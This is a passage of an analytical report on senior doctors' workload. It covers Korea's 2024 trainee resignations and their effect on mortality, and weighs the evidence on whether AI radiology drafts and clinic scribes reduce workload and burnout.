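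The ratios themselves do not apply to doctors reviewing AI drafts. An anaesthesiologist can cover three rooms because a trained person in each one watches the patient and calls for help. Drafting software flags a problem only if its developers have built in a warning, and the warning may fail on the same scans as the draft. The intensive care results come from units where nurses, and often junior doctors, were at the bedside all day, so they are no basis for assuming that a radiologist can safely sign any number of AI drafts.

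Supervisors also adapt to the people they supervise. A consultant learns which trainee tends to overlook small fractures, can ask why a trainee dismissed a shadow, and can expect the trainee to improve after a correction. A radiologist can also learn an AI model's typical errors, but an update may change them, and a correction improves later draft reports only if the developer uses it.

Errors may also be spread differently when an AI model drafts the reports. Eleven trainees wrote the Nottingham reports, so one trainee's blind spot affected only that trainee's share. A model's blind spot can affect every report it drafts, and a reviewer with the same blind spot could miss the error each time.

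A hospital can apply the method used in Nottingham to AI drafts by comparing them with the signed reports and counting the important changes. To learn how many errors the reviewer missed, it would also need other radiologists to read a random sample of the scans without seeing the drafts. If the drafts had as many errors as the trainees' reports, about 1,000 scans would be enough to estimate the share of errors the reviewer caught to within roughly ten percentage points. If they had a tenth as many, the hospital would need about 10,000 scans, and senior radiologists would have to read those as well.

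## What happened when trainees' work moved to senior doctors

When trainees work fewer hours, a hospital has to find someone else to do the work or treat fewer patients. Over the past two decades, limits on trainees' hours have gradually pushed some work towards senior doctors. South Korean hospitals had no time to adjust when more than 90% of the country's trainees resigned in February 2024. Most stayed away until about August 2025.

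### Limits on trainees' hours

In 2003, American training programmes limited trainees to 80 hours a week. Bandiera, Hynes and Spadafora (2014), in *Duty hour restrictions*, reviewed 24 publications on how such limits affected senior staff. Before the American change, 70% of faculty in surgical subspecialties expected their own hours to rise. In a survey five years later, 52% of faculty said they spent more time on clinical work, 65% felt more responsible for supervising care, and 72% said they spent less time teaching.

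Other studies in the review found that the limits had little effect on faculty in Canada. Bandiera and colleagues point out that most of this literature is opinion. Many senior doctors disliked the limits, so they may have been more likely to remember the extra work.

Supervision is a more concrete sign that work moved to senior doctors. *Effects of the reduction of surgical residents' work hours*, a review of surgical training, describes a 2009 study in which surgical faculty supervised trainees more closely after the limits, and closer supervision was associated with better patient outcomes. Across the studies in the review, outcomes did not change. The extra supervision may have made up for problems such as more frequent handovers. If so, the limits took up more of senior doctors' time, which a study of patient outcomes would not measure.

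Japan limited senior doctors' hours as well. Since April 2024, most doctors there may work no more than 960 hours of overtime a year, though trainees may work up to 1,860, which comes to roughly the American limit. For *Impact of Japan’s 2024 Physician Work Style Reform on Pediatricians’ Working Hours*, Ishikawa, Seto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 815 hospital paediatricians two months after the change. Of these, 31.0% worked at least 60 hours a week, down from 51.7% in a 2020 survey, and 4.9% worked at least 80 hours, down from 14.4%.

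These figures show no sign that work moved to senior doctors. The odds of working a 60-hour week were about a quarter as high for doctors aged 60 or over as for those under 30. But the survey did not measure who took over which tasks, and some of the recorded fall may not be real. A Japanese hospital can get permission to treat night duty as light standby work, which keeps it out of the overtime total. More than half of the paediatricians said their hospital had this permission, and 48% said their night duty was busier than the official definition allows.

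### What Korean trainees had done

The Korean dispute began when the government announced 2,000 more medical school places a year, an increase of about 65%, to relieve a shortage of doctors. Doctors' groups said the schools lacked the teachers and facilities for so many students, and blamed the shortages in essential specialties on low fees and the risk of prosecution. Trainees resigned in protest around 20 February 2024. As of 18 July, 12,380 of 13,531 trainees had not returned, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Resignation Rates Among Residents in Essential Departments*.

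Trainees had made up nearly 40% of the doctors in Korean university hospitals. In major Japanese and American hospitals, they account for about 10% of the workforce, according to *Impact of the South Korean government’s medical school expansion announcement*. *Korea’s 2024 reduction in medical research output amid physician residents’ resignation* (Yoo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes how trainees wrote prescriptions, ordered tests, carried out procedures, watched over inpatients and prepared the daily ward rounds. They also assisted specialists in emergency departments, intensive care and operating rooms.

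Korean trainees also worked very long hours for little more than the minimum wage. Heart surgery trainees averaged 102 hours a week in a 2022 survey cited in *Impact of Residents’ Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

If trainees make up 40% of a hospital's doctors and work 80 hours a week, while seniors work 60, the trainees supply 47% of all the doctors' hours. Each senior would have to work 113 hours a week to replace them completely. If the seniors worked 80 hours each, they would cover 71% of the original total, and the hospital would have to give the rest to nurses or treat fewer patients. Korean hospitals had seniors work longer hours, gave some of the work to nurses, and treated fewer patients.

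### Who took over

In *Impact of medical crisis on the critical care system in South Korea*, Chang, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked the specialists in charge of 71 intensive care units to compare January 2024 with June. The average number of trainees per unit fell from 2.3 to 0.1, and the specialists' average working week rose from 62.3 to 78.8 hours. The units increased their total number of nurse practitioners from 150 to 242, adding about three for every five trainees who left. Even so, 22 units closed a total of 127 beds.

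Hospitals also relied on "PA nurses". PA stands for physician assistant, but according to *The Tertiary Hospital Restructuring Project in South Korea*, the country has no separately licensed profession of that kind, and PA nurses are experienced registered nurses. Lee and Moon (2026) report in *Changes in Patient Characteristics and Early Clinical Outcomes Among Emergency Department–Admitted Inpatients* that the number of internal medicine doctors at Severance Hospital in Seoul fell from 344 in January 2024 to 219 a year later. PA nurses had a minimal role there before the resignations but provided a significant part of the care a year later.

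Before the resignations, two trainees covered nights in the heart surgery department at Seoul National University Bundang Hospital, one on the ward and one in the intensive care unit, with a more senior doctor on call at home. Afterwards, a single consultant covered both the ward and the intensive care unit, and PA nurses took the first calls. The department's three additional PA nurses did not arrive until August 2024. Consultants' median working week rose from 60 to 80 hours.

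Professors made some of the time for clinical work by doing less research. Yoo and colleagues counted 12% fewer Korean medical papers in 2024 than in 2023, while papers in engineering and the natural sciences increased. The government cut research grants in the same period, so the professors' clinical work probably explains only part of the drop. Intensive care doctors worked some of the longest hours, yet the number of papers in their field rose by 21%.

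### Surveys of professors

The most widely quoted figures on professors' hours come from the emergency committee of professors at Seoul National University's medical school and hospital, which was campaigning in the dispute over the government's plan. The committee surveyed 522 of the professors in April 2024. Asia Business Daily reported that 40.6% worked more than 80 hours a week and 16.0% more than 100. Of those who answered a question about rest after a 24-hour shift, 83% said they had no guarantee of time off the next day.

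The newspaper gave no response rate, and the professors with the worst rotas had the most reason to reply. The committee also had no figures from before the resignations. Still, the median of 80 hours at Bundang and the average of 79 in intensive care make the committee's results believable for the specialties with the heaviest workloads.

A 2025 national survey is harder to interpret. The research institute of the Korean Medical Association, the doctors' organisation that had fought the quota increase, surveyed professors at all 40 medical schools. According to Asia Business Daily's *Medical School Professors Work Excessive 74 Hours a Week... 59% Experiencing Burnout*, the professors worked an average of 74 hours a week, 16 more than they considered appropriate. They spent 22% of that time, about 16 hours, on patients. The average may include many professors of basic science, who had no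 trainees' work to take over.

The 59% burnout rate also does not show that the resignations made burnout worse. *Overwhelmed and Unnoticed* summarises a 2020 survey of 855 Korean medical faculty, in which 34% already had high emotional exhaustion and 66% had high depersonalisation. The two surveys used different measures, so their rates are not directly comparable.

*Impact of resident group action on orthopedic trauma care* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoided self-selection by testing all eight orthopaedic professors who remained at a regional trauma centre. Their average depression score rose from 3.75 to 4.63 out of 27, and their average score on the Epworth sleepiness scale rose from 4.87 to 6.00 out of 24. Both increases were statistically significant, but the later averages were still in the normal range. The professors also treated far fewer patients than before, which may have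 protected them.

Professors' actions are better evidence of a limit than their survey answers. Ten weeks after the resignations, professors at Seoul's five largest hospitals began taking one day a week off from clinics and planned operations, but still covered emergencies and inpatients. Asia Business Daily's *University Hospitals Expand 'One Day Off Per Week' Policy* reports that a national committee of professors also set a target of 60 hours a week, with 24 hours of rest after a night on call. The days off also put pressure on the government, so exhaustion was probably not the only motive.

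Some senior doctors resigned. Bundang's heart valve specialist left in August 2024, and the four remaining consultants divided up the valve operations. Professors' resignations also rose significantly at regional national university hospitals in the first half of 2024.

### Whether more patients died

Jeju National University Hospital is the main referral hospital on an island, so its patients could not easily go elsewhere. In the mass resignations, it lost 83 of its 84 trainees but kept almost all of its senior doctors. *The association of nationwide trainee doctor mass resignations in South Korea* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) compared the six months before and after the resignations with the same months a year earlier. Relative to the previous year's trend, the hospital admitted 9.5 fewer patients a day, and the average stay was one day shorter.

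The study detected no change in deaths, but it could easily have missed one. About 3% to 4% of the hospital's inpatients normally died, and the confidence interval included an increase of one percentage point. Kim, Ahn and colleagues also report a significant fall in readmissions among patients with other serious illnesses, but their confidence interval includes zero, so that result is not reliable.

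In the emergency department of another university hospital, specialists worked without trainees for 18 months. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the Korean Medical–Political Conflict on Septic Shock Care*, found that 27.2% of patients with septic shock died in hospital during that time, compared with 28.3% before. Patients got their CT scans about half an hour sooner and their antibiotics no later. But the department had only half as many patients at any time. The result suggests that seniors can do trainees' work safely when the hospital also cuts the number of patients, but it provides little evidence about what would happen with the usual number.

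| Study | Patients before and after | Died before and after | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Jeju, all inpatients | 9,104 and 7,507 | 3% and 3% | 0.1 points lower (1 lower to 1 higher) |
| Kang and colleagues, septic shock | 159 and 184 | 28.3% and 27.2% | Odds ratio 1.06 (0.53 to 2.11) |
| Lee and Moon, emergency admissions | 5,274 and 2,875 | 10.5% and 12.2% | Odds ratio 1.10 (0.95 to 1.27) |
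| Lee and colleagues, heart surgery, within 30 days | 422 and 259 | 3.1% and 4.2% | Odds ratio 1.62 (0.56 to 4.69) |

None of these studies found a significant increase in overall mortality. Only the study of emergency admissions was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about 25% in the odds of death.

That study did find more early deaths among patients who entered Severance's internal medicine wards through the emergency department. After the resignations, 2.1% died within 48 hours, up from 1.1% before. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.81 (confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

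The counts behind those percentages make the increase less alarming. There were 58 early deaths before the resignations and 59 after, while admissions fell by almost half. The number of patients in the most urgent triage category also hardly changed, from 236 to 240. The sickest patients seem to have kept coming while the others went elsewhere. Lee and Moon chose not to adjust for triage category, because the crisis may have affected who reached the hospital.

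Missing records could also have distorted the comparison. The researchers excluded 13.5% of admissions from before the resignations because of incomplete records, but only 2.3% of those from afterwards. If patients who died quickly were more likely to have incomplete records, the study undercounted early deaths in the first period.

### The heart surgery study

The clearest warning about patient safety comes from Bundang, where Lee and colleagues compared heart and aortic operations from 20 February to 30 November 2024 with those on the same dates in 2023. The number of operations between February and May fell from 154 in 2023 to 65 in 2024. It recovered to 100 in the autumn, still below the 132 of a year earlier. The median wait for surgery over the whole study rose from 17 to 36 days.

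Thirteen of 422 patients died within 30 days in 2023, and 11 of 259 in 2024. That difference could easily be due to chance. Failure to rescue, meaning death in hospital after a serious complication such as a stroke, kidney failure or pneumonia, was more common in 2024. Of the patients who had such a complication, 14 of 137 died in 2023 (10%) and 18 of 93 in 2024 (19%). After adjustment, the odds of failure to rescue were 3.64 times as high without trainees (confidence interval 1.33 to 9.98).

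The odds ratio of 3.64 probably overstates the effect. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 2.1, which is borderline statistically significant, and 32 deaths are too few for a stable model with several risk factors. One of those factors was the amount of blood each patient received, which can depend on the quality of care. At the 2023 rate, nine or ten of the 93 patients would have died, so the finding is based on eight or nine extra deaths.

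Sicker patients are an obvious alternative explanation, and patients were sicker in the first months of 2024, when the median predicted risk of death was 4.0%, up from 1.9% a year earlier. By the autumn, predicted risk was back to normal, but 6 of the 32 patients with complications died, compared with 4 of 46 the year before. These numbers are tiny, but they give no sign that the problem ended when predicted risk returned to normal.

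The timing of the deaths also helps explain why 30-day mortality looked stable. In 2024, 18 patients died after complications, but only 11 patients died of any cause within 30 days, so at least seven died in hospital after day 30. In 2023, at least one did. A hospital that monitored only 30-day mortality would have missed most of the difference between the two years.

### Why stable death rates can hide lost care

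In eight hospitals of a Catholic network, admissions to four internal medicine specialties fell by 17.4% in the year after the residents' mass resignation, while deaths per 1,000 inpatients remained stable. A death rate covers only the patients a hospital treats, so it can stay the same even when many others are turned away and have to find care elsewhere. *Impact of mass resident physician resignation on inpatient mortality and admissions* (2026) concludes that the apparent stability in mortality masked limited access to care and an unsustainable workload.

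Hospitals protected their most urgent patients. The trauma centre treated 43 severely injured orthopaedic patients in the six months before the resignations and 46 in the six months after, while the number with less severe injuries fell from 361 to 104. Cancer operations also dropped substantially at the largest hospitals, and Son, Jung and Joo (2026) found that general hospitals made up for only part of the loss. A patient whose tumour grows during the wait may die years later, after the period these studies covered.

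Transfers can also keep deaths out of a hospital's records. At Severance, the share of emergency inpatients who moved to another hospital rose from 9.5% to 15.8%, and Severance's death rate did not include any who died after the move.

A national study avoids this problem by combining data from 200 teaching hospitals. In *The physician strike in South Korea was associated with higher mortality*, Xiang reports that deaths within 30 days of hospitalisation rose by 0.39 percentage points (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.54), or about four more deaths per 1,000 patients. This does not contradict the Jeju study, whose margin of error was more than twice this increase.

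Some of the national increase probably happened because patients were sicker on average. Hospitalisations per head fell by 17.3%. If the patients who weren't admitted had almost no risk of dying, that fall would have raised a death rate of 2% to 2.4% with no extra deaths. But the number of inpatients in the data fell by only 6.6%, which would have raised the rate to 2.1%. So some patients probably died who would have survived in a normal year, though the study doesn't show how many.

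An estimate of 3,136 excess deaths between February and July 2024 deserves less confidence. The office of Kim Yoon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, compared hospital death rates with those of 2015 to 2023 and attributed the excess to the crisis, but Korea's population also aged considerably over those years. Asia Business Daily's *3,136 Patients Who Died Without Receiving Timely Treatment* (2025) reports only 110 excess deaths in tertiary hospitals, which relied most on trainees. Long-term care hospitals had 4,098, more than the national total, so other institutions must have had fewer deaths than expected. Some long-term care patients may well have died because they could not get into a larger hospital, but the estimate does not establish that.

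### Tired seniors or missing staff

The Bundang department lost its trainees at the same time as its consultants' hours went up, and its clinical fellows left ten days later. The results therefore don't prove that 80-hour weeks made consultants dangerous. With one doctor covering two units at night, a patient's deterioration could go unnoticed for longer even if that doctor was fully rested.

The missing staff may have mattered more than the surgeons' exhaustion. Faculty surgeons performed every operation in both years, so the main change was in who looked after patients before and after surgery. Operations also became 30 to 40 minutes shorter from the summer onwards. Exhausted surgeons would not be expected to speed up, although no longer having to teach while operating could have saved them time. Nationally, the rise in mortality was largest early in the walkout and then shrank. If accumulating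 exhaustion had been the main cause, deaths should have become more frequent over time, unless hospitals adapted quickly enough to hide the effect.

None of this rules out fatigue as a cause. To separate its effect from that of staffing, researchers would have to hold staffing constant and compare patients by how much their consultant had worked. They could, for example, compare complications on days after a consultant's night on call with complications on other days in the same months. Bundang had far too few deaths for this, but a group of hospitals that pooled its rotas and patient records might have enough.

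Hospitals also can't use the Korean studies to work out how many patients each senior doctor can safely supervise, because the people working under those doctors changed so much.

### Shorter strikes

Earlier doctors' strikes rarely led to a measurable rise in deaths. *Otolaryngology Involvement in Emergency Care for Dizziness* cites a meta-analysis of health care strikes in several countries that found no significant difference in hospital mortality. Lee and colleagues cite similar results from the strikes by English junior doctors in 2016, which lasted a day or two at a time. Senior doctors can cover strikes this short by cancelling clinics and planned operations, and catch up on sleep afterward.

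In August 2020, more than 80% of trainees in Korea went on strike for about a month over an earlier plan to train more doctors. One study found no effect on deaths among emergency patients, although their stays became longer. But trainees kept working in essential areas such as intensive care and emergency departments during that strike, as Lee and Moon note, whereas in 2024 they left those areas too.

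These strikes are therefore poor evidence that seniors can replace trainees indefinitely. A hospital can postpone most of the work that seniors have no time for if the trainees are away for only a few days, but over 18 months it has to do the postponed operations without them, and some of the seniors resign.

### After the trainees returned

Trainees began to return in the second half of 2025, but Lim (2026) reports in *Regional hospital crisis deepens in Korea as staffing shortages persist* that regional hospitals were still struggling to restore services in October 2026. That month, the union at Seoul National University Hospital announced an indefinite strike over staffing and pay. Jeong (2026), in *Resident physician vacancies lead to 200 nurses being reassigned*, links the dispute to nurses the hospital had moved to cover for missing trainees.

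Korea has been testing a 72-hour week for trainees. They are less tired and more satisfied, but *주 72시간 근무에 전공의 만족도↑... 교수부담·숙련도 저하 우려* (홍, 2026) reports an assessment that the pilot continues only because supervising specialists make sacrifices.

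## What AI assistance does to senior doctors' workload and burnout

Korean hospitals gave some of their missing trainees' work to nurses. Hospitals could also give some of that work to AI software, but in nearly all the arrangements researchers have studied, a doctor still handles every case. Whether that doctor's workload falls depends on how much time the software saves on searching images and writing reports, how much time the doctor spends checking its output for mistakes, and how many extra cases the department adds.

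Suppose AI drafts save a radiologist 30 seconds on each of 150 X-rays, or 75 minutes in total. Ten false alarms that take two minutes each reduce the saving to 55 minutes. If the radiologist then reports another 20 X-rays at 160 seconds each, that takes 53 of those minutes, and the working day is only about two minutes shorter.

### Time saved on searching and drafting

*Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in working hospitals and clinics. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported a saving, which was statistically significant in 13. But when the researchers pooled 12 comparable studies, they found no significant effect in any of the three groups: reading CT scans, colonoscopy, and how soon doctors reported scans that the software had flagged for bleeding in the brain.

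AI may still save time. For CT reading, the average saving was 0.6 standard deviations, which would be substantial, but the confidence interval ran from a saving of 2.0 to a slowdown of 0.8. The results varied too much for the average to be very informative, even among studies of one company's chest CT software. In one of these studies, the average reading time fell from 7 minutes 1 second to 5 minutes 28 seconds. In another, consultants took 14 seconds longer and trainees 67 seconds longer, though neither change was significant.

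Many of the studies were also weak. Only one of the 45 non-randomised studies had a low risk of bias, 17 studies did not explain how they obtained their times, and more than half of the 48 had actual or possible conflicts of interest. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, another review, counts 22 studies with better efficiency, two with worse and seven with no change. A count like this gives a small vendor-funded study the same weight as a large independent one.

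Some reported time savings benefit patients more than doctors. In one study that Wenderott and colleagues include, software moved scans with a suspected blood clot in the lung to the front of the queue. Reports on scans with a clot were ready 12 minutes sooner on average, but radiologists spent only 12 seconds less reading each scan.

The review's last search was in May 2023, and none of the 48 studies tested software that writes a whole report. Huang and colleagues ran the first large test of such software in everyday practice, in the Chicago area. They compared 11,980 X-rays reported with an AI draft against 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the software. Average time per X-ray fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%. Given the margin of error, the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds.

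Radiologists made about 31 word changes per 100 words of AI draft for a typical chest X-ray, and about 63 for other X-rays. But the time saved did not differ significantly between the two types. Colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and rated reports written with and without AI drafts as equally accurate.

The study did not assign drafts at random. Radiologists chose a template to bring up a draft, and they may have done so more often for straightforward X-rays. A comparison group without the software did not get faster over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department is unlikely to explain the time saved. The study ended in April 2024 and used a text model that was tiny by current standards, so newer software may well save more time.

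Smaller tests have found larger savings.

| Source | Task and readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | X-rays in everyday practice | 189 seconds | 160 seconds |
| *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) | Bedside chest X-rays, eight readers including students | 88 seconds | 25 seconds |
| *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* | 30 brain tumour scans, one radiologist with 25 years' experience | 86 seconds | 56 seconds |
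| *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) | CT scans, times reported by the readers | 26 minutes | 13 minutes |

In the chest X-ray experiment, AI could easily get credit for time that a structured form saved. Readers first dictated free text, which took 88 seconds. They took 37 seconds with a structured form, and 25 seconds when AI had already filled it in. The form therefore accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved, and a hospital could use one without buying any AI.

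The brain tumour result is encouraging because it comes from a very experienced doctor, but reporting such a scan involves more than 86 seconds of work. The neuroradiologists in Ivanovic and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes per scan, including interruptions. If the AI saved half a minute of that, it would cut the time by about 3%. *NV-Reason-CT* describes its 50% saving as a preliminary impression from readers trying out the software.

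The largest recent study, *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used timestamps to measure drafting time for 185,044 CT reports. The reports were written by 74 radiologists at two Beijing hospitals that had introduced software to find lung nodules. The study compared the change in drafting time for chest scans with the change for other scans, which the software did not read. Overall, AI appeared to add 0.86 minutes per report, but it added a non-significant 0.90 minutes at one hospital and saved 1.37 minutes at the other.

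The overall figure is misleading because the mix of hospitals changed. The hospital that saved time supplied 21% of the chest reports before the software arrived and 75% afterwards. Before the software, its chest reports took about nine minutes, compared with six elsewhere, judging from the paper's averages. The shift towards this slower hospital could therefore raise the overall average even if AI sped up its work. The statistical model adjusted for hospital, but it applied the same adjustment to chest scans as to other scans, although the gap between hospitals differed between the two.

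By the second year, the time saved at the faster-improving hospital had grown to 2.66 minutes per report. This suggests that radiologists need time to learn to use the software, though the evidence comes from only one hospital. Liu and colleagues timed only the juniors' drafts, so it is unknown how much the seniors benefited.

### Time spent on false alarms and disagreements

In two older studies that Wenderott and colleagues describe, doctors looked at the software's marks only after finishing their own reading. This added 23 seconds to the 118 they had spent reading a mammogram, and 22 seconds to the 75 they had spent on a CT scan. Reading was bound to take longer with this design, but the design also isolates the time doctors spent looking at what the software found.

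The share of that time spent on false alarms depends on how common the disease is. One hospital's software for detecting bleeding in the brain caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 93.9% of the scans without bleeding. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a bleed, it would raise about 44 correct alerts and 58 false ones. Developers can reduce the burden by flagging only urgent and unexpected findings. The software Huang and colleagues tested flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays for a collapsed lung, just over one a day, and 22 of those were false alarms. But it missed nine of the 33 cases it was meant to catch.

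Parikh and Lexa say that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with a false alarm, and that this slows them down and breeds resentment. Radiologists do this partly because some hospitals keep the AI's marks permanently with the images, where a lawyer could later find them. This is a clinicians' account and includes no timings. If each explanation took 20 seconds, the 58 false alarms in the example would take only about 19 minutes per 1,000 scans. The second look at each scan probably takes longer, and a department that runs many detection tools at once would have many more alarms to explain.

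Drafting software adds the work of correcting its text. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which reviewers found 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports. By that measure, correcting an AI draft should take about as much work as correcting a colleague's report, but radiologists don't usually have to sign a colleague's report, as they must with every AI draft.

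AI seems to save the least time on abnormal scans. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* cites a study of chest X-rays in which reading times fell when AI detected no abnormality but could rise when there was one. A senior doctor who receives mostly difficult cases would then save less time than the department's average.

Time is also an incomplete measure of effort, since a doctor can finish sooner and feel more drained. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that used validated scales of mental workload or burnout. Results for imaging AI were mixed, and some showed a higher workload. The review also cites an evaluation of AI for prostate MRI in which radiologists became more accurate but their workload did not fall. Gong and colleagues call the effort of checking AI output "verification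 burden". The idea is plausible, but none of the 21 studies measured this burden with a validated scale.

### What departments do with the time saved

At the speeds that Huang and colleagues recorded, a radiologist working eight hours without interruption would produce 152 X-ray reports without AI drafts and 180 with them. A department could keep the workload at 152 reports and give the radiologist an hour and a quarter for teaching, difficult cases or going home early. If it instead raised the workload to 180, the radiologist would sign 28 more reports in the same eight hours, and each shift would produce 18% more errors if the error rate per report stayed the same.

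Huang and colleagues describe the saving as a reduction in staffing from about 79 shifts to 67. Needing 12 fewer shifts helps a hospital that cannot fill its posts, and patients get their results sooner, but it does not make shifts easier for the radiologists who remain.

Can and Nawabi (2026), in *Between automation and alienation*, warn that managers may turn efficiency gains into productivity targets. They also suspect that AI will move doctors into what they call "supervision mode", where they check constantly and have no easier stretches to recover. Their article is a commentary and contains no data on how often either happens. Hospitals do have a clear incentive to set such targets, though, because they usually have to justify the cost of software, and it is easier to count additional reports than to measure how rested doctors are.

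Doctors may also choose to fill the time AI saves with more work. In many American practices, pay depends on work relative value units, so a radiologist who finishes early can earn more by reading another scan. Parikh and Lexa argue that AI only postpones the problem if the workload still exceeds what a radiologist can bear.

### Two Chinese surveys with opposite results

If AI lightened radiologists' work overall, those who use it might burn out less. Two surveys in China on this question appear to contradict each other.

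| | *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* | Deng, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to October 2023 | February to July 2024 |
| Respondents | 6,726 radiologists | 522 radiologists and technicians |
| Measure of AI use | How often | For how long |
| Burned out overall | 39.8% | 65.9% |
| Main result | 40.9% of AI users and 38.6% of others burned out | Longer use went with slightly less burnout |

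In the larger survey, the AI users had harder jobs to begin with. They typically worked 45 hours a week and read 131 images a day, compared with 40 hours and 100 images for non-users, and were far more likely to work in large hospitals. Among AI users, 42.9% were burned out, compared with 37.3% of non-users. Weighting the answers to make the two groups similar in workload, age, hospital type and other respects shrank the gap from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3.

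The remaining gap could be an effect of AI or of something the survey did not measure, such as how well departments were led, which affects burnout. The weighting was also imperfect, since the AI users still had slightly longer hours and more images.

The survey does contain some evidence that AI use affects burnout. Radiologists who used AI "consistently" had 1.39 times the odds of burnout of the other respondents, and those who used it "regularly" had 1.17 times the odds. The difference also came from emotional exhaustion, the dimension of burnout that extra work would be expected to affect most.

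The data only weakly support the claim in the paper's summary that the association between AI use and burnout was particularly pronounced under high workload. Radiologists who combined AI use with a high workload had the most burnout, but the workload alone could explain most of that, and the test for an additional effect of the combination was not statistically significant. Among consistent users, the odds ratio was 1.73 at low workload, 1.24 at medium and 1.60 at high, so it did not rise steadily with workload. Attitude toward AI made a clearer difference, with an odds ratio of 2.50 for consistent users who had little acceptance of AI and 1.30 for those who accepted it.

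The smaller survey found only a weak correlation between length of AI use and burnout (−0.112), so length of use accounted for about 1% of the variation in burnout. About a third of the respondents were technicians, who take the images and do not sign reports. The association held after adjustment for factors such as night shifts and pay satisfaction, but Deng and colleagues go too far in concluding that encouraging AI use helps to prevent burnout.

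Like most burnout surveys, these two cannot show whether AI use or burnout came first, so neither establishes cause. Burned-out radiologists may turn to AI for relief, as two Mayo Clinic researchers suggested in an editorial described in Radiology Business' *Frequent AI use may increase radiologists’ risk of burnout*. That would produce the larger survey's result even if the software helped. In the smaller survey, people who found AI exhausting may have stopped using it or left their jobs, leaving those who coped well as the long-term users. Hospitals that adopted AI early may also be better run.

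Both results could be correct. The surveys would classify someone who has used AI every day for a month differently from someone who has used it once a week for two years. Heavy use could be tiring at first and easier after a year, which would fit the slow improvement at one of the Beijing hospitals. Researchers could test this by introducing the software in some departments months before others and measuring burnout in all of them before and after. The radiologists Nedim Beste and Thomas Dratsch say in AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI save radiologists from burnout?* that the two Chinese surveys are the only published studies to directly assess the link between AI use and burnout.

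### AI that writes clinic notes

The evidence is more favourable for AI note-taking software in office medicine. This software, often called an ambient scribe, records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the doctor to edit.

For *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), Olson, Meeker and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians, most of them senior doctors, at six American health systems before and after 30 days of using an AI scribe. The share who were burned out fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, a drop of about 24 people among the 186 in the burnout analysis. The clinicians also reported spending 4.05 hours a week on notes outside clinic hours, down from 4.95, or about 11 minutes less per working day.

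The study had no control group. The participants were volunteers, who may have signed up during an unusually bad month and would have felt better a month later anyway. Only 272 of the 451 who enrolled completed both surveys, and those who disliked the software had less reason to finish. The answers were not anonymous, and the software's maker sent out the survey at five of the six health systems.

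The improvement also looks large for the time saved. In the German study of working hours, working one hour less per week was associated with a burnout score about 1% lower. In this study, the score fell by about 10%, although participants saved less than an hour a week. The scales differ, but the comparison suggests either that the study exaggerates the benefit or that most of the relief came from something other than the time saved. Participants' ratings of the mental effort of writing notes fell from 7.1 to 4.5 out of 10, which gives the second explanation some support.

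Other measurements of time saved vary. *A Scoping Review of the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Physician Burnout* (Ko, Shectman and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which documentation time per visit fell by 28.8% and after-hours documentation by 11.8%. Olson and colleagues cite research on another product that cut after-hours work by about five minutes a day after three months but showed no significant reduction after 180 days. According to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors who use the software for most of their notes save the most time.

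The best summary of the evidence up to January 2026 is the review by Gong and colleagues, who accepted both randomised trials and before-and-after studies. In three pooled studies, the odds of burnout roughly halved with AI note-taking software (odds ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). But the odds ratio expected in a new setting ranged from 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout could fall sharply or rise at the next hospital to try the software. In the two studies with comparable data on documentation time, the saving was small and not statistically significant. The reviewers rated the certainty of the burnout evidence as low, partly because it came from volunteer early adopters.

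Doctors can also spend the time they save on notes elsewhere in the visit. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated primary care visits, doctors spent 36.3% of the visit writing the note without AI and 11.2% with it. The visits were not significantly shorter, partly because doctors spent some of the saved time reviewing and editing the draft. They may still prefer such visits. In the study by Olson and colleagues, doctors' ability to give patients their full attention improved more than any other measure except mental effort.

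Participants in that study also agreed more strongly that they could add an urgent patient to a clinic session. That is good for patients, but it means a clinic could fill the saved time with more work, as a radiology department could.

### Why relief from paperwork may not carry over to reading scans

A doctor who checks an AI-written clinic note has just had the conversation it describes, so she can compare the note with her memory and correct a wrong dose in seconds. But a radiologist who receives an AI-drafted report has not yet seen the scan, and checking the draft properly means searching the images. That search is the most demanding part of the job and the part the draft was supposed to shorten.

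Much of a drafted clinic note records what the patient and doctor said, whereas nearly every sentence in a drafted radiology report is a judgement about what the images show, and a normal-sounding sentence may hide a missed tumour. The studies that Ko and colleagues reviewed all covered charting and excluded diagnosis, so they provide no evidence on whether drafts make diagnostic work less exhausting.

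Many clinic doctors write notes in the evening, after their last patient, so writing them faster can free up part of their evening. Radiologists normally write each report while reading the scan, with more scans waiting, so any time they save may go to the next scan.

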